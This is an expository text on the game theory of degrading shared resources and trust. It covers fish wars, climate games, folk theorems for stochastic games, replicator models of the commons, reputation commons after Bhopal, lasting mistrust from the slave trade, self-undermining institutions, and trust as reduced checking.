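Players who respond only to the stock can still threaten each other if they can tell from the stock that somebody has cheated. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where one season of overfishing permanently lowers every payoff by 1 unit, the fleets could cooperate while the stock is healthy and defect once it is poor. This rule deters cheating at the same discount factor as grim trigger, 0.40, because the stock becomes poor only through cheating and never recovers.

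A threat tied to the stock level works less well when the stock can recover. Suppose the two fleets in the great fish war agree to take 27.5% each when the stock is exactly 450,000 tonnes and 35.5% each at any other level. If cheating brings the stock down to 440,000 tonnes, one fleet can restore it alone by catching 81,000 tonnes for a season instead of 156,000. At δ = 0.9 the smaller catch is worth it, because it restores the agreement permanently. The threat to take 35.5% is therefore not credible, and the fleets need a better rule.

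Such rules exist in some games of this kind. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, characterised all the Markov-perfect equilibria of a class of games like Levhari and Mirman's. They found that players need not overuse the resource in these equilibria, and gave an example in which they use too little of it. This could happen if players expect a rush whenever the stock drops below some high level. They would then keep the stock at that level, even though they would all be better off fishing it down a little. The paper also showed that players' payoffs in a Markov-perfect equilibrium always fall short of the best they could achieve together.

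*Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games* (Jaakkola and Wagener, 2026) applies the idea to climate change, using a differential game, which is played in continuous time rather than in rounds. Five identical "major powers" gain from emitting carbon and suffer from the total in the atmosphere, and each sets its emissions according to that total alone. Earlier work had concentrated on the one equilibrium in which emissions fall steadily as carbon rises. As in the fish war, this equilibrium gives each country a bad incentive to use up the shared resource, here clean air, because if it emits more today, the others will emit less tomorrow.

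Jaakkola and Wagener worked out all the symmetric equilibria, including those in which emissions jump at certain carbon levels. In the best of them, countries cut their emissions to net zero when carbon reaches a fairly low level. If carbon rises above that level, they all emit more, and it drifts up to a much higher one. Each country stays at net zero because it doesn't want to trigger that rise. A single country could undo a small excess by itself, as in the fish-war example, but here it doesn't want to.

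In their calibrated example, moving from the usual equilibrium to the best one closes between 50% and 100% of the gap to full cooperation. Every other equilibrium in which the countries' prospects don't drop suddenly at some carbon level is at least as good for everyone, so the usual one is close to the worst available. *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (2025) likewise notes that researchers often study only the linear equilibrium, even though more efficient ones might exist. Much of the pessimism about players who respond only to the stock may therefore come from which equilibrium researchers choose to study.

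Jaakkola and Wagener conclude that climate negotiations can be seen as a search for a good self-enforcing rule rather than bargaining over the small gains that a prisoner's dilemma allows. This may be too hopeful, because every country would have to believe that the others would respond to a small overshoot by polluting more, even though that would hurt them too and every country would rather agree to go back. Jaakkola and Wagener acknowledge that each of their equilibria is open to this kind of renegotiation from some starting levels. They also describe their calibration as illustrative, and their model assumes that countries are identical, although real countries differ.

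### Taking the fish before others do

A rush can also start because players expect one. Suppose a stock holds 10 units of fish and gives each of two fleets 3 units a season forever if both hold back. Either fleet can empty it in one season. If only one does, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both try, they get 5 each. In either case, nothing is left afterwards.

A fleet that expects its rival to hold back should do the same if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, which means δ is at least 0.57. But a fleet that expects its rival to empty the stock should join in at any δ, since 5 is more than 3. When δ is above 0.57, holding back and emptying the stock are therefore both Markov-perfect equilibria at the same stock, and which one occurs depends on what the fleets expect of each other.

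The more patient a fleet is, the more certain it must be of a rush before joining in. Suppose it thinks its rival will either empty the stock this season or hold back for ever. With δ = 0.9, it should hold back unless it puts the chance of a rush above 92%. With δ = 0.6, that threshold falls to 20%.

*Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* shows that extraction at the maximum rate is an equilibrium if there are enough players. It also shows that, if the resource is productive enough, there are infinitely many other equilibria, some of which keep the stock close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time before overuse begins. A long period of restraint therefore doesn't rule out later overuse, even if the players never change their strategies.

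Jaakkola and Wagener found comparable failures in their climate model when the atmosphere already contains a lot of carbon. If all other countries are emitting heavily, a small country can't halt the rise even by stopping its own emissions, so it emits heavily too. Countries in this position can end up worse off than in the usual equilibrium. This outcome is possible only where no country can bring the carbon back down to the safer side by itself.

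## Can cooperation recover after the resource has been damaged?

Suppose two fleets take over a fishery that earlier overfishing has damaged. While the stock was healthy, mutual cooperation paid each fleet 3 a season, and cheating on a cooperating partner paid 5. In the damaged fishery each season pays less:

| | Other fleet cooperates | Other fleet defects |
|---|---|---|
| This fleet cooperates | R = 1 | S = −1 |
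| This fleet defects | T = 3 | P = 0 |

Let δ be 0.5. If the damage is permanent, cooperating every season is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which comes to 2. A fleet that cheats on a grim-trigger partner gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, so cheating is worth 3. No punishment is harsher, because a fleet that always overfishes never earns less than 0. Steady cooperation therefore can't return unless δ is at least 2/3. (The fleets could take turns overfishing, which would hold even at δ = 0.5. But the fleet that starts would earn 3.33 in total and the other 0.67, so they would have to agree on who starts.)

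Now suppose one season of mutual cooperation repairs the stock. Cooperating earns 1 this season and 3 in every later one. The later seasons are together worth 6 when they begin, or 3 today, so cooperating is worth 4 in total, while cheating is still worth 3. Recovery is now a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the minimum discount factor it requires falls from 0.67 to 0.40.

Fleets this impatient will cooperate only if the stock recovers quickly. If recovery takes two seasons of mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth exactly 3, the same as cheating. If it takes three, cooperating is worth only 2.5, so the fleets never start cooperating. Fleets with δ above 2/3 can cooperate over the damaged stock whether or not it ever recovers.

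### The cost of forgiving quickly

The fleets in this example inherited the damage. If they had caused it themselves, the prospect of repair would also have affected their decision to overfish.

Suppose both fleets know that they will repair the stock immediately after any defection. A fleet that cheats while the stock is healthy gets 5 this season. Recovery is worth 4 from next season, or 2 today, so cheating is worth 7 in total, compared with 6 for cooperating throughout. More patience doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, because the fleet gains 2 units this season and loses 2 next season, with no change after that. Since the later loss is discounted, cheating is better at any δ below 1.

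To deter cheating, there must be a penalty before the repair. The table shows several possibilities at δ = 0.5, where cooperating throughout is worth 6.

| What follows a defection | Value of cheating | Would both fleets rather skip to the repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate repair | 7 | – |
| One season of mutual defection, then repair | 6 | Yes |
| Two seasons of mutual defection, then repair | 5.5 | Yes |
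| Mutual defection for ever | 5 | Yes |
| One season in which only the victim overfishes, then repair | 5.5 | No |

The last column is about renegotiation, a problem in Cave's fish war, where both fleets may gain by dropping a punishment. Here, once a fleet has cheated, defecting forever earns both fleets nothing, while repairing the stock is worth 4 to each.

The punishment in the last row avoids this problem by making the victim better off. For one season the culprit holds back while the victim overfishes, and then both cooperate to repair the stock. The victim gets 3 that season and 5 in total including the recovery, so it would do worse by skipping straight to the repair, which is worth 4. The culprit gets −1 that season and 1 in total. It accepts this because refusing would earn it 0 for the season and it would still face the same punishment next year.

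Even this arrangement has a weak point. Skipping the penance would raise the fleets' combined payoff from 6 to 8, so a culprit that can pay its victim in cash could buy its way out. If they split the gain equally, cheating is worth exactly 6, and a culprit who bargains any better than that comes out ahead. (Hilbe and colleagues' simulations had a related trade-off, in which cooperation was most common when the chance of returning to the better game was neither very low nor certain.)

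### What patience can restore

At δ = 0.5, all of this depends on the exact payoffs. But if players are patient enough, the folk theorem for fixed payoffs allows nearly any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Dutta proved a version for stochastic games in 1995, assuming that players observe each other's actions. In *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2009), Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues extended it to players who see only the state and some public signal of what the others did. Their 2011 article takes the same approach.

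The theorem uses average payoffs per round. For a game that starts in state s, let

- F(s) be the set of long-run average payoffs that the players could reach together;
- mᵢ(s) be the lowest long-run average to which the other players can hold player i;
- E_δ(s) be the set of average payoffs that equilibria can produce at discount factor δ.

Suppose that F(s) and mᵢ(s) are the same for every starting state, so that they can be written F and mᵢ. Then, for every s,

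E_δ(s) → {v in F : vᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every player i} as δ → 1.

In words, if players are patient enough, then from any starting state some equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to any feasible division that gives each player at least mᵢ. The result also requires that the set on the right have an interior, which leaves room to reward and punish players separately, and that what players observe help them tell who deviated.

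The fishery meets the main condition when one season of cooperation can repair it. Starting from the damaged stock, two cooperating fleets average 2.8 each per season at δ = 0.9 and 2.98 at δ = 0.99, so the poor first season has little effect on the average. A fleet whose rival always overfishes averages 0 in the long run from either starting point. The fishery fails the condition when the damage is permanent, because the fleets can then average 3 each from a healthy stock but only 1 each from a damaged one, at any discount factor.

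Players who can't observe each other's choices can learn about them from changes in the state. In an example from Hörner and colleagues, two players take turns being in charge, and neither sees what the other chooses. The one in charge either takes 1 and gives the other 1, or takes nothing and gives the other 3. If the two choices lead to a change of turn with different probabilities, players can learn something about past choices from how often the turn changes. When the selfish choice passes the turn on 90% of the time and the generous one 10%, patient players can sustain an average of 1.5 each by always being generous. If both choices lead to the same probabilities, the only equilibrium gives each player 1. In a fishery, a stock assessment can therefore partly replace monitoring of catches.

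Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it is with fixed payoffs, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that fleets already defecting on each other will stop.

### Damage that nobody can undo

The theorem requires that the starting state not matter because it treats changes of state as temporary. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) proves its version by following play until the state returns to where it began. Until then, players respond only to the state. When it returns, they reward or punish each other for what happened in the meantime. If the state might never return, those rewards and punishments might never come.

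Fudenberg and Yamamoto assume that the game is irreducible, meaning that no single player can prevent it from reaching any state. This is stricter than the condition above. The repairable fishery doesn't satisfy it, because either fleet can block the repair by overfishing every season. Hörner and colleagues' theorem still covers the fishery, since blocking the repair doesn't let a fleet secure more than 0 for itself.

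Some such restriction is unavoidable, because no theorem can guarantee that patient players will be able to cooperate in every stochastic game. If two fleets fish for one season and the fishery then closes for good, whatever they did, both will overfish, however patient they are. This is a stochastic game with two states, and the second is absorbing: play never leaves it. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-off game can be written this way. They add that if part of the change in the state is irreversible, a single deviation can permanently change what players can achieve.

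Even when damage is irreversible, grim trigger can sustain cooperation while the stock is still healthy, as in the earlier example of permanent damage. Once the stock is damaged, however, the fleets can't return to the original payoffs. Hörner and colleagues' more general result covers such games, but it guarantees only payoffs that are available from every state. In this fishery, those payoffs total at most 2 a season for the two fleets combined, because that is all the damaged stock can yield.

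### Populations that copy success

The fleets so far have calculated the value of a recovery years ahead. In many populations, from bacteria to villagers on a shared pasture, individuals may simply copy whoever is doing well at the moment. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, modelled a large population of this kind. Let x be the fraction of cooperators and n the condition of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). Then

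ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)[π_C(x, n) − π_D(x, n)]

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

Here π_C and π_D are the present payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The first equation is the replicator equation, in which the behaviour with the higher payoff spreads. In the second, cooperators restore the resource at rate θ and defectors run it down at rate 1, so the resource improves when x is above 1/(1 + θ). A small ε means behaviour changes quickly compared with the resource.

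Weitz and colleagues first took payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for a full resource, the same as in the standard fishery, and swapped the payoffs of cooperators and defectors for a depleted one. The first equation then becomes

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n).

Cooperation spreads when the resource is less than half full and declines when it is more than half full. With θ = 2, the resource improves if more than a third of the population cooperates. If the resource starts out depleted and there are few cooperators, cooperation spreads first and then the resource recovers. Defectors then take over, because defection has the higher payoff when the resource is full, and they deplete it again. The cycle repeats forever with swings of the same size.

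The swapped payoffs are odd, since mutual cooperation earns more from a depleted resource than from a full one. Weitz and colleagues therefore also allowed any payoffs for which defecting always pays when the resource is full (subscript 1) and cooperating always pays when it is depleted (subscript 0). They proved that the swings grow if

(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀).

The resource then swings between depletion and recovery, coming closer to each extreme and staying near it longer with every cycle. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons. If the inequality is reversed, the swings shrink and the resource settles at an intermediate level.

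Two of their examples illustrate the condition. In the first, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is about 0.17. When nearly everyone cooperates, defecting becomes the better strategy only once the resource is 75% full. When nearly everyone defects, cooperating becomes better only once the resource has dropped below 50%. Players switch strategies too late, so the resource overshoots. In the second example, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.63, and the corresponding thresholds are a third full for defecting and below 49% for cooperating. Both switches come early, and with θ = 2 the system settles with a third of the population cooperating and the resource about 40% full. Averting the tragedy in this model therefore falls well short of full recovery.

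All this assumes that a depleted resource makes cooperation the better choice for each individual. Weitz and colleagues also worked out what happens otherwise:

- If defecting always pays in the depleted state too, everyone ends up defecting and the resource stays depleted.
- If cooperating pays there only when enough others cooperate, the result is the same from any mixed start. Even a population of mostly cooperators restores the resource, loses its cooperators while the resource is full, and has too few of them when it runs low again.
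- If cooperating pays there only when most others defect, the resource either stays depleted despite some cooperation or settles at an intermediate level.

The damaged fishery at the start of this section is a prisoner's dilemma, so it belongs to the first case. Two fleets that look ahead can restore it at δ = 0.5, but a population that copies currently successful strategies never will. Someone has to fish less at a loss before the resource improves, and imitators have no reason to do so. They can avoid the tragedy of the commons only if a lone cooperator does better than the defectors around it when the resource is depleted. A subsidy for fishing less in bad years might make this possible.

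### Leaders, followers and the speed of repair

In Weitz and colleagues' model, the resource changes only in response to behaviour, but some resources also change on their own, as when fish breed or pollutants decay. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) added these processes in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*. They found that the outcome depends strongly on how fast the resource changes relative to behaviour, and also on four incentives. When the resource is rich, players may gain by being the first to exploit it heavily ("leading a gold rush") or by joining others who already do. When it is poor, they may gain by being the first to hold back ("leading an environmental movement") or by joining others who do.

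When all four incentives are positive, lasting cycles require the product of the two incentives to follow to exceed the product of the two incentives to lead. This is Weitz and colleagues' inequality in another form, but Tilman and colleagues add that the resource must respond slowly enough compared with behaviour. In one of their examples, with a decaying pollutant, the product is 3 for following and 2 for leading, so cycles are possible. Solving their equations with these values shows that cycles occur only if the environment's speed relative to behaviour is below about 0.065. Above that, the system settles with 58% of players using the low-impact strategy. Weitz and colleagues found no effect of speed because their model is a special case, in which the environment switches from improving to worsening at the same level of cooperation whatever its current state.

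If players gain nothing by being the first to switch to high-impact behaviour when the resource is rich (leading a "gold rush"), or the first to switch to low-impact behaviour when it is poor (leading an "environmental movement"), there are two stable outcomes, one with a rich resource and one with a poor one. A population that starts close enough to the poor outcome stays there, even though everyone would keep to low-impact behaviour if the population reached the rich one.

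Tilman and colleagues modeled an ordinary fishery by assuming that a boat's profit is proportional to its effort and rises with the stock. If low effort leaves a stock that is profitable to fish and high effort leaves one that isn't, the fishery settles into a stable mix of low-effort and high-effort boats. It doesn't cycle, because the first boat to change its effort gains exactly as much as the ones that follow. Cycles can appear if a way of fishing becomes more efficient as more boats adopt it.

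The initial amount of a shared resource can matter more than the initial number of cooperators. In *The Durability of Public Goods*, Brown and Taddei (2007) studied a public good that cooperators build up and that decays gradually, in a game where cooperating benefits cooperators only if enough of the good exists. In the usual version of this game, the amount of the good is simply the current number of cooperators, and cooperation takes over if more than half the population cooperates at the start. But when the good builds up slowly and there is none to begin with, defectors can take over even if 90% of the population cooperates at first. Cooperators incur losses while the good accumulates, and their numbers shrink faster than it grows. In the slowest case they simulated, defectors always won if the good started below 0.2 and cooperators always won if it started above 0.8, however many of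 each there were.

In these models, cooperation may therefore not be enough to save a badly depleted resource. Wang and Fu (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, review work on common-pool resources that similarly finds that a very slow-growing resource can't recover from depletion, even when punishment is tough enough to make the population cooperate.

### When accurate choices make things worse

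Imitators need to know only who is doing well. Paarporn (2023), in *The madness of people*, replaced imitation with logit learning, in which each person compares the present payoffs of both actions and usually, but not always, picks the better one. If g is the payoff advantage of cooperating, a person who reconsiders chooses to cooperate with probability

e^(βg)/(1 + e^(βg)).

The number β measures how rational people are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the action with the higher payoff. The equation for the resource is the same as Weitz and colleagues'.

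Paarporn chose payoffs for which imitation always ends in tragedy. When the resource is full, defecting always pays, and when it is depleted, cooperating pays only if enough others cooperate. Cooperators also restore the resource more slowly than defectors damage it, with θ = 0.8 in the main example, so at least 56% of people must cooperate to keep the resource from declining. The outcome depends on β:

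| Rationality β | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.37 | The resource collapses |
| 0.37 to 5.68 | The resource settles at an intermediate level |
| 5.68 to about 7.84 | Cycles, though near the top of the range some starting points lead to collapse |
| Above about 7.84 | The resource collapses |

People who choose almost at random cooperate only a little more than half the time, which isn't enough for the resource to recover. As they become more rational, more of them cooperate when the resource is low, and it settles at a higher level, up to about 57% of full.

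The resource collapses again when people choose even more accurately, because nearly all of them defect while it is plentiful. By the time it runs low, there may be too few cooperators left to make cooperation worthwhile, which in this example requires more than a quarter of the population to cooperate. Less accurate choosers make enough mistakes to keep some cooperation going, and the others can then join in. Paarporn proved that the collapsed state is stable when rationality is high enough. The evidence that every starting point leads there when rationality is above 7.84 comes from simulations.

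Paarporn uses "rational" narrowly, to mean responding accurately to current payoffs without considering later ones. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the folk theorems, where patience makes recovery possible. A fleet that knew exactly what it earned from each action this season and ignored next season would be highly rational in this sense, but it would never repair the damaged fishery.

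Misjudging the resource can also help. *Bayesian eco-evolutionary game dynamics* (Patra, Das Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2025) models people who prefer heavy harvesting when they think the resource is plentiful and light harvesting when they think it is depleted, but their observations of its condition contain random noise. In the model, this noise can prevent the resource from being wiped out. Both here and in Kleshnina and colleagues' model, where not knowing the state sometimes helped, people copy successful behaviour rather than plan ahead.

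### When the rewards of cooperation grow

In the models above, cooperation struggles because the resource has become poorer. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, found that it can also collapse while the potential rewards are rising. They simulated 100 players in an endlessly repeated donation game with cost C and benefit B. Each player has a memory-one strategy and its own payoffs. Now and then a mutation changes one or the other, and players tend to copy those who earn more. A mutation that raises the benefit also raises the cost, along the line

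B = 1.25C + 1.75.

The population starts at B = 3 and C = 1, and at first cooperative strategies dominate. Among cooperators, a player earns more if B − C is larger, and B − C rises with C along this line. So selection pushes both upwards. But the ratio of benefit to cost falls, and with it the range of cooperative strategies that can resist defectors:

| Cost C | Benefit B | Reward B − C | Ratio B/C |
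|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2.33 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 |

Win-stay lose-shift needs the benefit B to be at least twice the cost C, so it fails once C passes 2.33. Defectors eventually take over, and the average payoff often falls even though mutual cooperation would now yield more than it did at the start.

This seems to contradict the finding that cooperation does better when a valuable game is at stake, but the payoffs change for different reasons in the two models. In Hilbe and colleagues' model, the cost of cooperating is fixed, so the more valuable game also has the higher ratio of benefit to cost, and players lose access to it when somebody defects. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, the payoffs change through mutation and selection, whatever the players did in the last round, so the change adds no penalty for defecting. It only raises the stakes while increasing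 the cost of cooperating relative to its benefit.

Stewart and Plotkin's variations support this reading. Cooperation survived when mutations raised the benefit without changing the cost. It also became more common when the benefit and cost were linearly related and the cost rose faster than the benefit. Presumably, players then earned more with a lower cost, so selection reduced both the benefit and the cost while raising the ratio of benefit to cost. In another version, mutations could let a player whose partner defected recover part of the lost benefit. Cooperation collapsed there too, but the game then became a snowdrift game, in which most players alternated between cooperating and defecting.

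## Are trust and institutional capacity shared resources that defection uses up?

The mackerel states' yearly talks depend partly on whether each government expects the others to keep their agreements. A government that breaks one may leave the rest less willing to make another. If so, the models of a degrading fishery might also apply to a trust stock, meaning shared confidence that others will keep their word, which good conduct raises and bad conduct lowers.

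Trust is a common-pool resource only if one player's breach makes others less willing to deal with players who did nothing wrong. Suppose a buyer at a fishing harbour finds that one boat has sold him last week's catch as fresh. If he then avoids only that boat, its crew has damaged only its own reputation. If he can't tell which boat the fish came from and starts buying at another harbour, the honest crews lose a customer too.

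Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, call a shared reputation a "reputation commons". For example, news of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products. Following the economist Jean Tirole, they argue that members of a group share a reputation because it is hard to observe what each one does. Governments can have the same difficulty. The United States could not work out which chemical firms had contributed to its toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a clean-up fee.

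Unlike a fish stock, which shrinks with every catch, trust usually grows when both sides honour a deal, and only a breach uses it up. A closed fishery recovers because the fish breed, but parties that stop dealing with each other get no chance to show that they are reliable.

### A trust stock in numbers

The numbers in the following illustrative model don't come from data. Trust lies between 0 and 1. It rises by 10% of its distance from 1 after a round in which everyone cooperates, and halves after a breach. When both players cooperate, each earns 3 × trust − 1, because partners who trust each other less make smaller deals but still cover the same fixed cost of 1. Players who don't deal earn 0.

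| History | Trust | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Clean rounds needed to return to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach | 0.8 | 1.4 | – |
| One breach | 0.4 | 0.2 | 11 |
| Two breaches in a row | 0.2 | −0.4 | 14 |

After one breach, dealing is still barely worthwhile. After two breaches, it loses money for two rounds (−0.4, then −0.16) and becomes profitable again in the third. If both players were sure to cooperate from then on, the later profits would outweigh those losses at any discount factor above 2/3.

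When several pairs of players draw on the same trust, each pair would rather wait while others play the losing rounds, then start dealing once trust has passed 1/3. If every pair waits, nobody rebuilds trust. This problem adds to the usual obstacles to recovery in the damaged fishery.

Sharing trust can also weaken the deterrent against a breach. Suppose ten firms with δ = 0.9 each earn 3 × trust − 1 a round. If customers judge each firm separately, a breach cuts trust in the firm from 0.8 to 0.4, when it would otherwise have risen to 0.82. The firm earns 1.26 less in the next round, and the gap shrinks by a tenth each round after that, so its total discounted loss is about 6 units. If customers can't tell the firms apart, and one breach lowers trust in all ten by a tenth as much, to 0.76, the firm that breached loses only 0.85 units and the other nine lose about 7.7 between them. A breach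 that gains 2 units is therefore unprofitable in the first case but profitable in the second.

The deterrent weakens here because the harm is spread across all ten firms, so the culprit bears only a small part of it. If a single breach instead halved customers' trust in every firm, the culprit would still lose 6 units, and so would each of the others.

### Chemical firms after Bhopal

Barnett and King tested whether American chemical firms share a reputation. They studied 735 firms with chemical operations and 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000 that each injured or killed someone. For the five days after an accident, they compared the other firms' share prices with the prices predicted from movements in the whole market.

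Two events divide the period. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Late in 1989 the main American trade association began introducing Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme that, among other things, had firms open their plants to visitors and tell people living nearby about the risks.

| Period | Typical fall in the share price of other firms in the same line of business |
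|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

For comparison, an average accident over the whole period cost the firm responsible about 1.4%. So between 1985 and 1989, uninvolved firms lost almost as much as the responsible firm normally would.

The improvement after 1989 came from accidents at member firms, which now did less harm to everyone else. Belonging to the programme gave a firm no extra protection when another firm had an accident. Members were therefore paying for something that benefited the whole industry, and Barnett and King say that their study doesn't explain why firms joined. (Whether the programme made plants any safer is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

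Share prices are an indirect measure of trust. They fall when investors expect lower profits, and investors may have expected stricter regulation or more expensive insurance without trusting the other firms any less. An accident is also not necessarily a defection, though it can reveal that a firm has been skimping on safety. The figure for the years before Bhopal is uncertain because only about 4% of the observations come from that period, about as many as three or four accidents would produce.

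If the result is right, the illustrative model is wrong about how damage changes from one breach to the next. In the model, the second breach does less damage than the first because it halves a smaller amount, but after Bhopal, a later accident did more. Barnett and King quote an explanation from the psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber: a small incident in an unfamiliar system can have immense social consequences if people take it as a sign of catastrophes to come. A train wreck that kills many people may cause less alarm, because people already know that trains sometimes crash.

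### How long lost trust stays lost

Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked students how much each of a series of imaginary news reports about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its management, and bad news changed their trust more than good news did. The illustrative model has this asymmetry built in, but Slovic's study can't supply its numbers because the students were judging invented reports, and the bad events may have been more serious than the good ones. Slovic also asked about trust in only one plant, so the answers don't show whether bad news about it would have lowered trust in others.

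In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) examined whether the transatlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades still affect how much people trust each other. Early on, raiders and armies took nearly all the captives. Later, people also kidnapped or tricked members of their own communities and sold them. They could exchange captives for guns, so betraying a neighbour gave them some protection in a dangerous place. When a missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 former slaves in the 1840s how they had lost their freedom, almost a fifth said relatives or friends had sold them.

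Nunn and Wantchekon combined estimates of how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group with a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people from 185 groups in 17 countries. Respondents rated their trust in relatives, neighbours, their local council and others from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot). Those whose groups had lost more people, relative to the land the group occupied, trusted all of them less. When losses were one standard deviation higher, trust was about 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower. The effect is small, accounting for roughly 1% of the differences between individuals in trust of neighbours, but the slave trade had ended about a century before the survey.

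The groups that sold the most people might have been less trusting to begin with. To check this, the researchers compared groups by distance from the coast, since traders took fewer people from further inland. Groups further inland are more trusting today. In Asia and Europe, which had no such slave trade, trust had no significant relation to distance from the coast. This makes it more likely that the slave trade itself lowered trust.

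They also found that people today place less trust in members of the heavily raided groups, although nobody alive took part in the trade. If trust is a shared resource, defection should harm innocent players, and it seems to have done so here. But members of those groups may also actually be less trustworthy now, because the trade damaged the laws and institutions around them.

Nunn and Wantchekon can't say why the effect has lasted. Communities may be stuck in an equilibrium where mistrust is the sensible response to everyone else's mistrust. Trust may instead be returning slowly after a shock that lasted 400 years. Or traders may have captured more of the trusting people, leaving less trusting people to raise the next generation. Trust would probably return without help only if the second explanation is right. The case also differs greatly from a broken fishing agreement, because it involved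 centuries of abduction, with foreign buyers paying for the captives.

### Institutions that wear themselves out

Mistrust may also last because it weakens institutions. Nunn and Wantchekon describe a model by the economist Guido Tabellini in which people inherit norms of cooperation from their parents and then vote on how strictly the state should enforce the rules. After a shock weakens those norms, the next generation votes for weaker enforcement. People then behave worse, and their children have good reason to mistrust others.

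In this model, conduct and institutions change each other. *A theory of endogenous institutional change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) offers a general account of how that happens. An institution is self-enforcing if complying with it is an equilibrium. Over time, the institution may change what Greif and Laitin call quasi-parameters, which are conditions that people treat as fixed, such as their wealth, weapons or loyalties. The institution is self-reinforcing if these changes allow it to survive in a wider range of circumstances, and self-undermining if they narrow that range. A self-undermining process changes behaviour only when it reaches a critical level.

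In the standard fishery, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger works if δ is at least 0.5. Suppose δ is 0.6, and each peaceful year the fleets put some of their profits into bigger boats, which would help them if the agreement broke down. This raises P, the payoff from mutual defection, by 0.1 a year, so the threshold, 2/(5 − P), rises too. For six years nobody cheats and nothing seems wrong. In the seventh year P reaches 1.7, the threshold passes 0.6, and the agreement fails. Cooperation lasts that long only if the fleets don't foresee the failure. If they knew which year would be the last, they would have no reason to cooperate in that year, and therefore none in the year before it either.

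Medieval Genoa is one of the historical cases in Greif and Laitin. Rival clans had fought over the city, and from 1194 it hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a limited term with his own soldiers. He was strong enough to help defeat any clan that attacked another, but too weak to seize the city. This kept the peace, and trade grew. But each clan still had reason to arm itself and gather followers in case the arrangement failed, and growing wealth helped it do so. The arrangement eventually broke down, and the clans fought again.

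Venice had similar clans but limited how much any of them could gain from controlling the city's ruler, the doge. This made building up a private force less worthwhile, so the clans weakened and the institution became easier to sustain. But an institution can reinforce itself while fewer and fewer people benefit from it. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, describe how a broad group of merchants used their wealth from trade to push for limits on the doge and for a parliament, which Venice established in 1172. From 1297, a small group of especially rich merchants blocked further competition.

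Breaches by some firms can also use up a regulator's capacity to investigate others. Suppose ten firms could each gain 2 units by breaking a rule, and the regulator can investigate two breaches a year, with every investigation ending in a fine of 5. A firm that breaks the rule alone is certain to pay the fine, so it complies. If five other firms are breaking the rule, the regulator can investigate only two of the six breaches. The expected fine falls to 1.67, so the sixth firm gains by joining in. With the same rule and staff, universal compliance and universal cheating are both equilibria.

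If the regulator can carry out only one investigation a year instead of two, cheating becomes worthwhile for a firm once two others cheat, rather than five. Losing information can reduce the number of investigations just as losing staff can, because if firms stop reporting their own problems, each case takes longer. As in Genoa, the loss may have little visible effect at first, since a regulator with one investigation a year still deters everyone as long as everyone complies.

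### Trust as a reason to stop checking

Checking takes effort for other players as well as for regulators. *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust by the effort it saves, so a player trusts a partner to the extent that it doesn't check whether the partner cooperated.

In the main example, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, each check of the partner's last move might reduce a player's payoff by 0.25. A tit-for-tat player, who copies that move, has to check every round. A trusting player checks every round only until cooperative moves outnumber defections by a set number, the trust threshold. It then cooperates and checks one round in four, returning permanently to tit-for-tat if it catches the partner defecting. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner and a trust threshold of 3, tit-for-tat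 earns 37.5 units and the trusting strategy about 46.

Trust of this kind can be exploited. Perret and colleagues include a strategy that cooperates until its partner stops checking regularly, then always defects. On average, the partner catches it after about four rounds. By their formulas, the exploiter earns about 10 units over 50 rounds, while two trusting players earn 46 each. Over 10 rounds, however, it would earn 9.2 units, more than the 8.8 they would each earn. The value of a long relationship protects the trusting player, as does the model's assumption that nobody regains lost trust.

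In simulations where players copy successful strategies, the option to trust a partner, by checking their moves less often, increased cooperation most when the temptation to defect was high. Trust made little difference in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, unless players sometimes made mistakes. Mistakes made trust more useful because a player who checks less often also retaliates less often against accidental defections. But when trusting players checked only one round in 25, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma, although it rose in the other two games.

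Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply the same definition to people who use AI systems and the developers who build them. Users choose whether to adopt a system and how often to check it. Developers choose whether to pay for safety, and those who don't face a penalty when users adopt their systems. The analysis of very large populations finds three stable outcomes:

- users adopt nothing and developers build unsafe systems, which can happen if unsafe systems harm their users;
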